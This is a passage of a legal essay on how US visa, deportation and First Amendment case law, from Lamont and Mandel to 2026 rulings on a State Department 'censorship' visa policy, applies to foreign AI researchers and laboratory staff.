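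If he gets the visa and enters the country, his position improves. Since Saylor's ruling, he can stay until he finishes his doctorate, as long as he follows the rules of his status. If the government cancelled that status without good reason, he could challenge the decision as the students did in 2025. When he graduates, a laboratory could request an H-1B visa for him without paying the $100,000 fee, which generally does not apply to workers who change status inside the United States. The separate fee of about $103,000 could apply to him if the department adopts it.

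Going home for a visit would be his greatest risk. While he was away, the State Department could revoke his visa, or the President could suspend the entry of Chinese AI researchers. He would then be outside the country with his thesis unfinished. Like Chae Chan Ping, he would hold a document that no longer let him return.

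## Americans' right to hear an excluded foreigner

A foreign researcher abroad has no constitutional right to enter the United States, but Americans who invited him can sue over their own right to hear him. The Supreme Court recognised this kind of claim in 1972 but, in the same decision, made it very hard to win. Judges check whether officials gave a lawful reason for refusing the visa and rarely examine whether it is true.

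### Foreign mail and the *Lamont* case

The listeners' right comes partly from a dispute about mail. Under a 1962 statute, officials held back unsealed mail from certain countries if the Treasury Department classed it as "communist political propaganda". The Post Office then sent the addressee a card and destroyed the item unless he returned the card within 20 days.

In July 1963 Corliss Lamont, a philosopher who published political pamphlets, received a card about a copy of the *Peking Review*, an English-language magazine from the Chinese government. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, he did not subscribe to it and had no idea who had sent it. He sued instead of returning the card. The Post Office said it would treat the lawsuit as a request for his mail, and asked him to drop the case because he no longer had anything to complain about. It tried the same tactic on Leif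 Heilberg, a Danish toolmaker in San Francisco who was waiting for a pamphlet in Esperanto, which a government lawyer handed to him in the courtroom.

In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled without dissent for the two addressees. Justice William Douglas wrote that the government could not make people ask in writing for their mail. He thought many would be afraid to, especially teachers without tenure and people whose jobs depended on a security clearance. Douglas called this a "narrow ground" and did not discuss a general right to receive information. Justice William Brennan went further in a separate opinion, arguing that free speech would achieve little if willing readers could not receive it. He reasoned that the right belonged to the addressees, so it did not matter whether a foreign government had any right to send them propaganda.

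The Knight Institute describes *Lamont* as the first case to hold definitively that listeners have First Amendment rights independent of the speaker's. The result supports that description, but the broad principle owes more to Brennan's opinion and to later cases that adopted it. *Lamont* was also an easy case on security, because a government committee had concluded in 1960 that it could not show that delivering the withheld mail would add a significant threat, and the government's lawyers did not claim that any large public interest was at stake. Under *Lamont*'s reasoning, officials could not make American researchers register before reading papers from a Chinese university. The case does not settle whether the same rule would apply to a foreign publication that was truly dangerous.

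### The Belgian Marxist

Seven years later, in *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the right to a person instead of a magazine. Ernest Mandel was a Belgian journalist and economic theorist who called himself a revolutionary Marxist. At the time, the Immigration and Nationality Act barred foreigners who advocated or published the doctrines of "world communism". The Attorney General could waive the bar for a temporary visit if the State Department or a consular officer recommended it. Mandel had received waivers in 1962 and 1968, apparently without being told that he needed them.

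In September 1969 Mandel applied to visit for six days and speak at a Stanford University conference on technology and the Third World. Invitations followed from Princeton, Columbia and elsewhere, so he applied again for a longer trip. The State Department recommended a waiver, but the Immigration and Naturalization Service, acting for the Attorney General, refused to grant it. The agency wrote that Mandel's activities on his 1968 visit had gone far beyond its stated purposes and were a "flagrant abuse" of his opportunities to speak.

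Mandel's offences were minor. He had spoken at more universities than his visa application listed, and had addressed a reception in New York where posters by French students were later auctioned to pay for student protesters' legal defence. The State Department had acknowledged that he might not have known of any conditions on his visa. He gave his next New York speech by transatlantic telephone.

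Mandel sued with eight American professors who had invited him or expected to debate with him. They conceded that he had no right to enter, and relied on the professors' right to hear and question him in person. Two of the three judges on a district court agreed with them. The Supreme Court reversed the decision, six to three.

The government argued that it had restricted only an action, Mandel's journey, not anyone's speech. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the majority, rejected this argument because the statute in *Lamont* had also regulated something physical, the entry of mail, yet the Court had found that it infringed the readers' rights.

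The government also argued that the professors did not need to hear Mandel in person, because they could read his books, play tapes of his speeches or telephone him. Blackmun replied that this overlooked the special qualities of "sustained, face-to-face debate, discussion and questioning". He said such alternatives might matter if the Court had to weigh the professors' interest against the government's, but he did not think they eliminated the professors' interest.

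Video calls can replace a visit much better than a telephone line could in 1969, so a judge who weighed the two interests today might find this argument more persuasive. It would still be weaker for research than for a lecture. Justice Thurgood Marshall's dissent quoted a letter from Albert Einstein, who had accepted an invitation to lecture in Leiden and remarked that people discussing unfinished work struggle to understand each other unless they talk face to face.

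### Where the argument stops

The professors' argument has three premises:

1. People in the United States have a First Amendment right to receive ideas, including from foreigners.
2. Excluding a speaker they have invited burdens that right.
3. The government must justify the burden in court.

Blackmun accepted that the professors had a right to receive ideas and that Mandel's exclusion affected it. The government must usually show that a restriction on speech serves an important enough interest, and judges check the evidence, but Blackmun did not apply that test. He held that when officials refuse a waiver for a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason, courts will neither look behind that reason nor weigh it against the First Amendment interests of people who want to meet the applicant.

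He based this partly on the plenary power doctrine. As he understood them, the professors had conceded that Congress could exclude everyone who held Mandel's views. They argued only that, since Congress had provided for waivers, officials had to respect the First Amendment in deciding who got one. They pointed out that officials almost always granted waivers. In 1971, the Attorney General granted 6,196 of the 6,210 that the State Department or a consular officer had recommended.

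Blackmun objected that the professors' argument would "prove too much", because almost every excluded foreigner has somebody in the United States who wants to talk to him. If every such claim succeeded, the power to refuse a waiver would be worthless. If only some did, judges would have to weigh the audience's interest against the government's in each case, and might end up counting listeners or deciding whose ideas were worth hearing.

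Marshall, joined by Brennan, had a good answer to this, which was that a judge can ignore the audience and the speaker's ideas and ask only whether the government has a compelling reason to keep the speaker out. Marshall would have accepted a real threat to national security as such a reason. He also argued that this case concerned the rights of citizens, so the old exclusion cases, which concerned only the rights of foreigners, were irrelevant.

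Marshall said even a brief look would show that the stated reason for refusing Mandel was "a sham". The government's lawyers had not relied on it in court. Blackmun used it anyway, because it let him avoid deciding whether the Attorney General could refuse a waiver for no reason, a question that is still open.

Douglas, who had written *Lamont*, dissented on a different ground. He did not believe Congress had meant the Attorney General to choose among lecturers' ideas, and would have limited the Attorney General's discretion to matters such as national security and drug smuggling. He asked whether an Attorney General could otherwise exclude someone for believing in evolution or plate tectonics.

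Neither dissent would have guaranteed a visa to a foreign AI researcher whom the government suspected of spying. Marshall's approach, though, would have required officials to show a judge why they suspected him.

### Four speakers and one word in the statute

Blackmun did not define "facially legitimate" or "bona fide", so later courts had to. Under their decisions, a reason is not legitimate if the statute doesn't allow it.

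In 1983 the State Department refused visas to four people whom Americans had invited to speak: Tomás Borge, Nicaragua's interior minister; Nino Pasti, a former Italian general who had become a peace activist; and Olga Finlay and Leonor Rodríguez Lezcano, two Cuban specialists on family law and the status of women. Officials relied on a provision against visitors who would "engage in activities" prejudicial to the public interest, but they mainly objected to the visitors' presence. *Reagan v. Abourezk* (1986), the Solicitor General's petition to the Supreme Court, explains that officials thought admitting Borge would send a "very wrong message" about American policy in Central America. Pasti had planned his trip for when the United States was deploying new missiles in Europe.

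The trial judge applied the *Mandel* test and ruled for the government. The D.C. Circuit set that ruling aside in *Abourezk v. Reagan* (1986), in an opinion by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then an appeals judge. She agreed that foreign policy could be a reason to exclude someone under the provision, but doubted that "activities" included merely being in the country. The court sent the case back for more evidence of how the State Department had used the provision over the years.

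Ginsburg also ruled that the department could not use the "activities" provision to get around Congress. A separate law directed the Secretary of State to recommend waivers for most people whom the Act excluded only for belonging to a communist organisation. To exclude such people under the "activities" provision, officials needed a reason independent of their membership. Judge Robert Bork dissented, warning that the courts were starting to intrude on foreign policy.

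The Supreme Court split evenly in 1987, which left Ginsburg's decision in place without making it a national precedent. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Baker v. City of New York* records that the trial judge ordered the government to issue the visas in 1988, and that the government appealed in two of the three lawsuits. The appeals court then dismissed the Cuban women's case because a presidential proclamation had suspended the entry of Cuban officials and people regarded as Communist Party members. After more than five years in court, the women's hosts still could not bring them to New York.

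Listeners are therefore more likely to win by arguing that officials misread the law than by arguing that officials were wrong about the speaker. But the government can respond by citing a different legal ground, and since *Trump v. Hawaii*, challenges to a presidential proclamation have been unlikely to succeed.

### The scholar who gave to charity

Tariq Ramadan, a Swiss scholar of Islam, accepted a professorship at the University of Notre Dame in 2004. The government revoked his visa shortly before he was due to move. A Department of Homeland Security spokesperson cited a provision on endorsing terrorism, but the government later said this was not the reason. Ramadan resigned from the post, then applied for a visa to attend conferences. The American Academy of Religion and two other organisations that wanted to hear him sued, and a judge ordered officials to decide on his application.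 They refused it in September 2006 for a new reason.

The new ground for excluding Ramadan was that he had given about $1,336 to a charity between 1998 and 2002. The charity had passed money to Hamas, which the United States classes as a terrorist organisation. The Treasury did not list the charity until 2003, and such gifts became a reason for exclusion only with a 2005 change in the law, which also applied to earlier gifts.

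The Second Circuit's *American Academy v. Napolitano* (2009) contains the fullest definition of the *Mandel* test. The government had argued that *Mandel* covered only the Attorney General's waivers, and that no court could review a consular officer's refusal. The judges disagreed, finding it odd to review a cabinet member's decision but not a consular officer's. They then defined the two halves of the test:

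- A reason is **facially legitimate** if the statute, correctly interpreted, makes it a ground for exclusion, and the officer gives an assurance that he knows or has reason to believe that the applicant did something the statute covers.
- It is **bona fide** unless the challengers make a well-supported allegation that the officer acted in bad faith.

The judges also applied the rule against looking behind a refusal literally, and would not ask whether the evidence supported the officer's belief. They nevertheless sent Ramadan's case back because of a possible legal error. The statute allowed him to show that he had not known, and had no reason to know, that the charity was funding terrorism. He could hardly do so unless the officer first told him of the accusation, and the record did not show that the officer had. In January 2010 Secretary of State Hillary Clinton lifted the bar on Ramadan,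 so no court ever decided whether he had known about the funding.

The Second Circuit also reviewed how other courts had handled evidence. They had not all gone equally far.

| Case | Reason for the refusal | How far the judges looked |
|---|---|---|
| *El-Werfalli v. Smith* (1982) | Too general to assess | The judge read classified material to find the specific reason, but did not test whether it was true |
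| *Allende v. Shultz* (1988) | The applicant's earlier speeches | The court struck down the refusal because the law did not allow exclusion for those speeches |
| *Adams v. Baker* (1990) | Support for, and personal involvement in, violence by the Irish Republican Army | The court checked only that officials had enough evidence for a reasonable belief |
| *Bustamante v. Mukasey* (2008) | Suspected drug trafficking | The court would not consider the claim that officials were mistaken |

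*Adams* is the most favorable of these cases to the applicant on evidence, but even there the government only had to show that its belief was reasonable. None of the four courts held a trial on what the applicant had actually done.

### Husbands, wives and shorter reasons

The Supreme Court has since considered how much officials must explain, though in cases about marriage. In *Kerry v. Din* (2015), Fauzia Din, an American citizen, wanted to bring her husband, Kanishka Berashk, from Afghanistan. Officials refused him a visa under the Act's terrorism provision, which covers many kinds of conduct, without saying what he had done. Din argued that this denied her due process, meaning a fair procedure before the government takes away something the Constitution protects.

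Din lost 5–4, without a majority opinion. Justice Antonin Scalia and two others thought she had no constitutional right at stake. Justice Anthony Kennedy, joined by Samuel Alito, assumed she had one and applied the *Mandel* test. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Kerry v. Din* treats his opinion as controlling. In Kennedy's view, if a statute lists specific facts that the officer must find, officials usually need only cite it. A challenger who suspects bad faith must affirmatively show it. Din's own statement that her husband had worked for the Taliban government also influenced Kennedy, because it made a link to terrorism at least plausible.

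Kennedy's version of the test is easier for officials to meet than the Second Circuit's, which also requires the officer's assurance about what the applicant did. The Supreme Court described Kennedy's approach with approval in *Trump v. Hawaii*, so officials can now often meet the test by only citing a statute.

Nine years later, *Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024) removed most of the protection that Kennedy had assumed for spouses. Sandra Muñoz, an American citizen, had married a man from El Salvador. A consular officer refused him a visa, citing a provision on people who come to engage in "unlawful activity". Officials disclosed only during the lawsuit that they believed he belonged to the gang MS-13, which he denied. The Ninth Circuit had ruled for Muñoz, partly because it considered the provision too vague for a citation alone to explain the refusal.

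The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for five of the six that a citizen has no fundamental right to have her foreign spouse admitted, so Muñoz could not demand a reason. She also rejected a separate procedural right to an explanation under *Mandel*. The decision left the First Amendment claim in *Mandel* available, which gives a professor who wants to debate with a foreigner a stronger constitutional claim than a woman who wants to live with her foreign husband. But Barrett described the *Mandel* claim as a narrow exception that the Court had assumed to exist.

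### Who may sue

The foreign speaker can add little to the case, because the Supreme Court has held that foreigners outside American territory have no First Amendment rights. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020), American health organisations challenged a requirement that recipients of government funds for fighting HIV abroad adopt a policy opposing prostitution and sex trafficking. The Court had ruled in 2013 that the government could not impose this requirement on the American organisations themselves, but it now held, five to three, that their legally separate affiliates in other countries had no such protection.

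Justice Stephen Breyer replied in dissent that the condition still distorted the American organisations' own message, since the public saw them and their affiliates as one body. The majority's rule matters to AI companies because many have separately incorporated offices abroad. If the government excluded a researcher who worked for a laboratory's British subsidiary, the American parent would have to bring the case and rely on its own rights. Mandel's lawyers said that even he was a plaintiff only because he was "symbolic of the problem".

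To challenge a foreigner's exclusion in court, Americans need more than a general interest in what that person has to say. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. They argued in part that they had a right to read other people's posts. The Court ruled against them, six to three, without deciding whether the officials had acted unlawfully. Justice Barrett wrote that a listener has standing, the right to bring a case, only with a concrete and specific connection to the speaker. She gave the professors in *Mandel* as an example, because they had invited Mandel to speak.

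An American researcher cannot sue merely because fewer Chinese colleagues come to conferences. She could sue if officials had refused a visa to a particular colleague she had invited to a particular conference. Listeners therefore have difficulty challenging the indirect effects of a visa policy, such as when foreign researchers stop applying because they expect a refusal. Those researchers may never receive an invitation that an American could base a lawsuit on.

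### A laboratory invites the Beijing applicant

Suppose the San Francisco laboratory that employs the Canadian tester invites the Beijing applicant to a three-day workshop to present a published method for detecting deceptive answers from AI models and discuss it with the safety team. A consular officer refuses him a visa, citing the provision that bars people who come to violate or evade export law. The laboratory believes the officer is wrong.

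**Standing.** The laboratory and the researchers who signed the invitation can probably sue. The plaintiffs should include American citizens, because all the professors in *Mandel* were citizens. The invitation provides the specific connection to the applicant that *Murthy* requires. The applicant himself can join only as a symbolic plaintiff. The laboratory's position would be weaker if it had offered him a job. The Second Circuit applied *Mandel* to listeners who want an applicant to present his views in the United States, and the government would argue that an employer mainly wants his work.

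The government will cite the export provision. Preventing illegal exports is a legitimate aim, and the provision is more specific than the one in *Muñoz* because it is limited to export violations. A judge would probably accept the citation. The laboratory could argue that Kennedy's test requires more explanation because the provision names no particular act that the officer had to find. The Supreme Court has not settled that point.

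The case would be harder to predict if the only reason officials gave was "security grounds". The Second Circuit expressly left open how its ruling would apply when an officer withholds the specific provision. The government might offer to show the judge a classified explanation in private. Following *El-Werfalli*, the judge could read it to identify the reason, but neither the laboratory nor the applicant could respond to it.

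Collecting his publications, letters from his professors and proof that he has no links to the military would probably not help the laboratory. San Francisco is in the Ninth Circuit, where *Bustamante* applies, so a judge would not consider an argument that the officer had made a factual mistake.

The laboratory has a better argument if it can frame the dispute as one about law. Export rules exempt published research, so presenting and discussing a published method cannot violate them. If the record showed that the officer had treated the workshop itself as an illegal export, he would have misread the statute, and the laboratory could rely on *Abourezk* and *American Academy*. But the officer may have believed that the applicant also intended to collect the laboratory's secrets between sessions, and the judge would not second-guess that factual belief.

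The laboratory could also overcome the test by showing that officials refused the visa in bad faith. An email in which an official proposed the refusal to punish the laboratory for criticising the government would be strong evidence. Without such an email, showing that the laboratory had recently criticised the government would probably not be enough. The laboratory would need the government's internal records to prove bad faith, but a judge may dismiss the case before ordering officials to hand them over.

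The government would probably win at an early stage. If the laboratory showed a legal error, the court would most likely order officials to reconsider the application, and they could refuse it again for a better reason. The workshop would be over long before then. Mandel applied in 1969 and lost in 1972, and Ramadan's exclusion lasted more than five years. The case could continue after the workshop if the laboratory still wanted to invite the applicant and he still wanted to come, as the D.C. Circuit allowed in *Abourezk*, but the models he had planned to discuss would be obsolete by then.

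The laboratory would have even less chance of success if the officer could cite a proclamation suspending the entry of all Chinese AI researchers.

The laboratory can still invite him to present his published method by video, which requires neither a visa nor an export licence.

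## Speech rights of foreign researchers already in the country

Foreign researchers who live in the United States have freedom of speech, unlike researchers abroad. It is less clear whether this freedom stops the government from deporting them for what they say. The Supreme Court has given officials broad power to deport, but in 2025 and 2026 two federal judges ruled against policies that used immigration law to punish opinions. Their rulings give more protection to a researcher whose views officials dislike than to one they distrust because of her nationality or the secrets she might learn.

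### Three Supreme Court cases on deportation

Harry Bridges, an Australian who had lived in the United States since 1920, led the dockworkers' union on the Pacific coast. The government spent years trying to deport him over alleged links to the Communist Party. In *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945) the Supreme Court ruled for him, and Justice William Douglas wrote that foreigners living in the country have freedom of speech and of the press. But the Court decided the case on narrower grounds, finding that officials had interpreted "affiliation" with the party too broadly and had relied on statements that their own rules excluded.

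In *Harisiades v. Shaughnessy* (1952), the Court let the government deport three long-term residents for having once belonged to the Communist Party, even though their memberships had ended before Congress made past membership a ground for deportation. The government can cite the case to justify deporting people for their political associations. Justice Robert Jackson rejected the residents' First Amendment claim by relying on a 1951 decision upholding prison sentences for the party's leaders, which suggests that the Court gave foreigners the same weak protection it then gave citizens. Since 1969, the government has been able to punish a citizen for advocating violence only if she intends to cause it imminently and is likely to succeed, so *Harisiades* may permit less today than it did in 1952.

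The third case, *Reno v. American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee* (1999), mostly concerns when a court may intervene. The government was trying to deport a group of foreigners, who said it had singled them out for their links to a Palestinian organisation. The Supreme Court held that a 1996 statute barred them from suing to halt the proceedings, despite their First Amendment claim and their argument that waiting would deter others from speaking. Justice Antonin Scalia added that someone in the country unlawfully generally cannot fight deportation by proving that officials chose him for his views, though he left open an exception for outrageous cases. So if a researcher has broken the terms of her visa, the government can probably deport her for that, even if officials noticed her only because of something she wrote.

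### The visa policy against "censorship"

On 28 May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a policy of refusing visas to foreigners who were "complicit in censoring Americans". The policy relied on the foreign-policy provision of the Immigration and Nationality Act and also covered the targets' immediate families. *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), the ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that later suspended the policy, describes the internal memo behind it. The memo's examples of censorship included threatening people with arrest for posts on American platforms, fining the platforms and detaining their employees. Most of these are things only a government can do. The State Department first used the policy in July 2025, against a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court and several of his colleagues and family members.

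The department went much further in a cable reportedly sent to consular officers on 2 December. Officers were to search the work histories and LinkedIn profiles of H-1B visa applicants for work on misinformation, fact-checking, compliance, "trust and safety" (protecting the users of online services from abuse) or content moderation (deciding what a platform removes, labels or leaves up). If they found any, they were to try to declare the applicant ineligible. The cable's wording could cover staff at AI companies, such as an engineer who trains a chatbot to refuse requests for election disinformation.

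Three days later the European Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social media platform, roughly $140 million under European law. Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people. On 23 December he barred five Europeans from the United States:

- Thierry Breton, a former European Commissioner, who had warned Musk in 2024 that X could face penalties;
- Imran Ahmed, whose Center for Countering Digital Hate reports on hate speech and urges advertisers and platforms to act on it;
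- Clare Melford, whose Global Disinformation Index rated news sites by their risk of spreading disinformation;
- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German nonprofit that helps targets of online abuse get content removed.

Ahmed was already living in the United States as a permanent resident when Rubio declared him deportable on 19 December, without telling him in advance. On 25 December a judge in New York temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

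### Who could sue, and over what

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research is a nonprofit with about 500 members in 47 countries, including Ahmed's and Melford's organisations. It sued on 9 March 2026 and asked Chief Judge James Boasberg to suspend the policy while the case continued.

In May, the government asked Boasberg to dismiss the case on the grounds that the coalition had suffered no injury, according to Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al* (2026). Its lawyers argued that foreign members who stayed away from events did so by choice. Boasberg thought the choice was predictable, because Rubio had publicly warned people in the field to "reverse course" or face the same treatment. One witness, Emma Briant, a British visiting professor at Notre Dame, said she now weighed even speaking invitations within the United States against the risk of detention.

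Boasberg also found that the policy had damaged the coalition's own work. Foreign members would not put their names to its report on the state of their field. It had stopped holding events in the United States and had split its annual summit into two gatherings so that nobody had to cross a border, which cost tens of thousands of dollars extra. This damage gave the coalition a firmer basis for suing than the listeners' right the professors in *Mandel* used, because it did not have to show that officials had kept out a particular speaker it had invited.

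The government next argued that the court had no authority to hear the case, citing the 1999 decision and several provisions that send disputes over visas and deportations elsewhere. Boasberg held that these apply to foreigners fighting their own deportation or the loss of their own visa, not to an organisation challenging a policy. He contrasted the coalition with Mahmoud Khalil, a pro-Palestinian activist whom the government had arrested and put in deportation proceedings. A federal appeals court had ruled in 2026 that Khalil must first take his constitutional claims through the immigration system. An organisation whose members fear deportation may therefore get a ruling sooner than a person the government is trying to deport.

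### Boasberg's reasoning on viewpoint

On 14 July 2026 Boasberg ruled that the policy was probably viewpoint discrimination, meaning that the government treats people worse because of the opinions they express. Officials were punishing people who wanted platforms to remove or label more content, while foreigners who wanted less moderation had no comparable reason to worry. The government said it was targeting conduct, namely censorship. Boasberg answered that this conduct consisted of reports, petitions, research and advocacy, and that calling it censorship did not change that.

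The coalition had challenged the whole policy, so it also had to show that the unlawful uses were substantial compared with the lawful ones. Boasberg accepted that the government may act against foreign officials who use state power to suppress Americans' speech, and thought that at least the Brazilian case fitted that description. Breton was a closer case because he had written to Musk as a commissioner, while the other four had held no state power.

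According to Radsch (2026), in *Dispatch from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, the government's lawyer argued at the hearing that the targets had worked for or with foreign governments. Radsch belongs to the coalition, but the ruling also records the lawyer's claim that people with no ties to a foreign government had nothing to fear. When Boasberg asked how this fitted the December cases, the lawyer said it would not be fair to judge the policy by them. Boasberg did so anyway because Rubio had announced those cases as the policy in action.

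The government also relied on the *Mandel* test and *Trump v. Hawaii*, under which courts defer heavily to decisions about entry. Boasberg rejected this argument for three reasons. First, the policy applied to people already living in the country and burdened an American organisation's own speech, whereas the deference cases concern keeping foreigners out. Second, even under *Mandel*, officials could not make protected speech a "facially legitimate" reason for penalising someone by labelling it censorship. Third, unlike the travel ban in *Trump v. Hawaii*, the policy was not neutral on its face and did not follow a worldwide review.

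A higher court could easily disagree with the second reason. Mandel was a Marxist whom the law barred for his opinions, and he still lost. Congress has also expressly allowed the Secretary of State to exclude someone for lawful beliefs or statements if the Secretary personally decides that admitting them would compromise a compelling foreign-policy interest. The Secretary must also notify four congressional committees. Boasberg replied that this power covers decisions about individuals and cannot justify a general policy against one side of a debate. He supported his reading of *Mandel* by citing the trial judge's opinion in *Abourezk*, which the appeals court had set aside on other grounds.

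The judge's first reason is the strongest, because it rests on the difference between entering the country and living in it. But it depends on his finding that the visa refusals and Ahmed's deportation case were part of a single policy. The government argued that they were separate, even though it had cited the visa policy in its own documents to justify the case against Ahmed. If an appeals court agreed that they were separate, residents might keep their protection while applicants abroad lost it.

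### What the July order does

Boasberg suspended the policy under the Administrative Procedure Act instead of issuing an injunction, an order telling officials what to do. In 2025 the Supreme Court limited judges' power to issue injunctions that protect people outside the lawsuit, but the appeals court in Washington ruled in June 2026 that this limit does not apply to suspending an agency's policy. The July order therefore covers everyone the policy could affect, including people outside the coalition.

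The order doesn't give anyone a visa or cancel the decisions against the five Europeans. Officials can still refuse or deport a researcher on grounds unrelated to protected speech. Boasberg also declined to bar the government from retaliating against coalition members for taking part in the lawsuit, because he saw no concrete threat of retaliation yet.

As of late November 2026, the policy was still suspended. The coalition had asked Boasberg to clarify his order and was waiting for his answer, according to *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, a case page by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the coalition. The page lists no appeal.

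### The professors' case

Judge William Young in Massachusetts had already ruled on a similar policy after a full trial. In March 2025 the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association sued over the arrest and attempted deportation of foreign students and academics who had supported the Palestinian cause. Young heard 15 witnesses over nine days in July (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Knight Institute Files Notice of Cross-Appeal*, 2026).

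A Homeland Security official, Peter Hatch, testified that analysts had examined a list of more than 5,000 people from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that profiles critics of Israel. Two professors described how the arrests had affected their political speech. The Harvard Crimson identified one of them as Megan Hyska, a philosopher at Northwestern University. The government's lawyer told Young that there were "nuances" to foreigners' constitutional rights.

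Young disagreed, ruling on 30 September 2025 that foreigners lawfully in the country have the same free-speech rights as citizens, a broader statement than the Supreme Court needed to make in *Bridges*. He also found that Rubio and Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, had acted "deliberately and with purposeful aforethought", as El-Bawab (2025) reports in *Judge finds Trump administration violated constitutional rights of pro-Palestinian protesters*. AAUP's *Landmark Ruling Blocks Ideological Deportation Policy Targeting Pro-Palestine Scholars* quotes his conclusion that they had carried out two executive orders through a "viewpoint-discriminatory" policy meant to "chill protected speech". In one of those orders, Executive Order 14161, which also preceded the censorship policy, President Trump asked officials to recommend action against foreigners who undermined Americans' constitutional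 rights.

Young's findings rest on better evidence than Boasberg's, which relied on documents and written statements at an early stage of the case, but Young's remedy was narrower. In January 2026 he declared the policy unlawful but refused to issue a broad injunction. Instead, courts are to presume retaliation if the government changes the immigration status of a foreigner who belonged to one of the two associations when they sued. Young called this a "conclusive presumption", but the government can rebut it by showing an appropriate reason for the change, according to Bloomberg Government's *Noem, Rubio Slammed for ‘Breathtaking’ Free Speech Plot*.

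Association members may have to reveal their membership to use this protection, which is awkward for people who fear the government's attention. In a brief supporting the professors, the ACLU of Maine (2026) argues that any injunction must respect members' right to keep their associations private, and that Young could have protected non-members too. Both sides have appealed. Written arguments are complete and the parties are waiting for a hearing date, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*.

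| Person | Protection from Boasberg's order | Protection from Young's order |
|---|---|---|
| A fact-checker abroad who applies for an H-1B visa | Officers cannot use the suspended policy against her, but can refuse her for another reason | None |
| A permanent resident who studies disinformation and belongs to none of the groups that sued | The suspension covers him too | No presumption of retaliation |
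| A foreign professor who joined the AAUP before it sued and supports Palestinian protests | None, unless officials use the censorship policy against her | The government must show an appropriate reason for changing her status |
| A Chinese AI researcher whom officials exclude for his nationality | None | None |

### When the reason is nationality or sensitive work

An AI researcher whom the government excluded for his nationality, or because his work was sensitive, could still try to build on these rulings. His best argument would start with the December cable. It listed fields of work rather than opinions, but Boasberg found that it discriminated by viewpoint because officials were treating work in those fields as support for one side of a debate. If the State Department told officers to refuse applicants who had worked on "AI safety", the instruction would cover a field in which many people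 want stricter rules for AI companies, but not an engineer who only makes models faster. A court could conclude that the department was using the field as a proxy for the opinion.

A university or safety organisation could also sue as the coalition did. If foreign colleagues withdrew from its papers and workshops, it could claim an injury to its own research and ask a judge to suspend the policy for everyone. The government might still lose even if it showed that the policy favoured no viewpoint, because courts are also suspicious of rules that single out speech by its subject. A ban on discussing how AI models deceive people would do that whatever the speaker concluded.

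The government's best argument is that restrictions based on nationality don't depend on a researcher's opinions. A ban on Chinese nationals would exclude both those who want AI regulated and those who don't. A rule about who may see model weights depends on what someone could do with them, and a researcher who cannot see them may still publish her views on AI policy. The reasons Boasberg gave for not following *Trump v. Hawaii* would even help the government here, because it could supply both of the features he found missing by commissioning a study of trade-secret theft and writing an order that mentioned only nationality and occupation.

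As in other visa cases, challengers to a ban based on nationality would have a much stronger case if they argued that officials lacked the power to impose it. In August 2026 a court struck down a halt on immigrant visas for people from 75 countries because the Secretary of State had no authority to order it, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Amid Reports of Mass Visa ‘Pause,’ Groups File Emergency Motion* (2026).

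Whether a ban based on the kind of work raises speech concerns depends largely on which work officials choose. Excluding people who have designed chips for the Chinese military takes no position in any public debate, whereas excluding people who test whether chatbots spread propaganda looks much more like the policy that Boasberg suspended. The hardest case to prove would be one in which officials enforced a neutral rule on sensitive technology mainly against researchers who had criticised the government. A court would then need evidence of the officials' motives, such as the officials' testimony in the professors' trial.

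### A safety researcher who speaks out

Suppose the Canadian tester publishes an essay arguing that the government should not have let Anthropic resume selling Fable 5. The First Amendment protects the essay as long as she is lawfully in the country. If the State Department adopted a policy of deporting such critics, an organisation she belonged to could ask a court to suspend the policy.

She would have a harder time if officials acted against her alone. With no general policy to challenge, an organisation would have little to sue over, and the 1999 decision would probably stop her from suing to halt her deportation. She would have to raise her constitutional claim in the immigration system and then in an appeals court, perhaps while in detention. Deporting her for the essay under the foreign-policy provision would require the Secretary of State to decide personally that her presence compromised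 a compelling foreign-policy interest. That decision would be difficult to justify if the essay were about American regulation, but easier if it urged other countries to ban American models.

Officials might also find a reason unrelated to what the essay says. If a magazine paid her for it, for instance, they might say she had worked without permission, since a work visa usually covers one employer.

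If the tester criticised her own employer, the First Amendment would not stop the laboratory from firing her, because it restricts the government, not private companies. Employment or whistleblower law might protect her. Unlike a citizen, she would lose the basis for her stay along with her job, and would usually have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her status or leave. If the laboratory asked officials to remove her and they agreed, she would again have a constitutional claim, but against the government.

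The green-card holder could publish the same criticism with less risk, because she does not need an employer to stay in the country. But Ahmed had a green card too, and Rubio still declared him deportable. Either woman might leave her name off the essay, as the coalition's foreign members did with its report.

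## The security argument for exclusion by nationality

Courts will probably accept a restriction based on nationality more readily than one based on opinions, but a lawful restriction can still be poor security policy. Supporters argue that hostile states steal secrets through laboratory staff and that excluding those states' citizens is the surest defence. The known espionage cases are better evidence that such theft happens than that excluding citizens is the surest way to prevent it.

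### The argument and its supporters

The argument has four premises:

1. Hostile states want the secrets of frontier AI laboratories.
2. Recruiting or planting an employee is a practical way to get them.
3. A person's nationality helps to predict whether such a state will recruit or coerce her.
4. Excluding people of that nationality lowers the risk by more than it costs.

The best version of the argument is about coercion and doesn't depend on Chinese researchers being disloyal. An honest engineer may have parents in Beijing whom the security services could threaten. The threat might come years after she joins the laboratory, so no check at hiring could reveal it. A laboratory can't take back stolen model weights, so it may not get a chance to learn from its first mistake.

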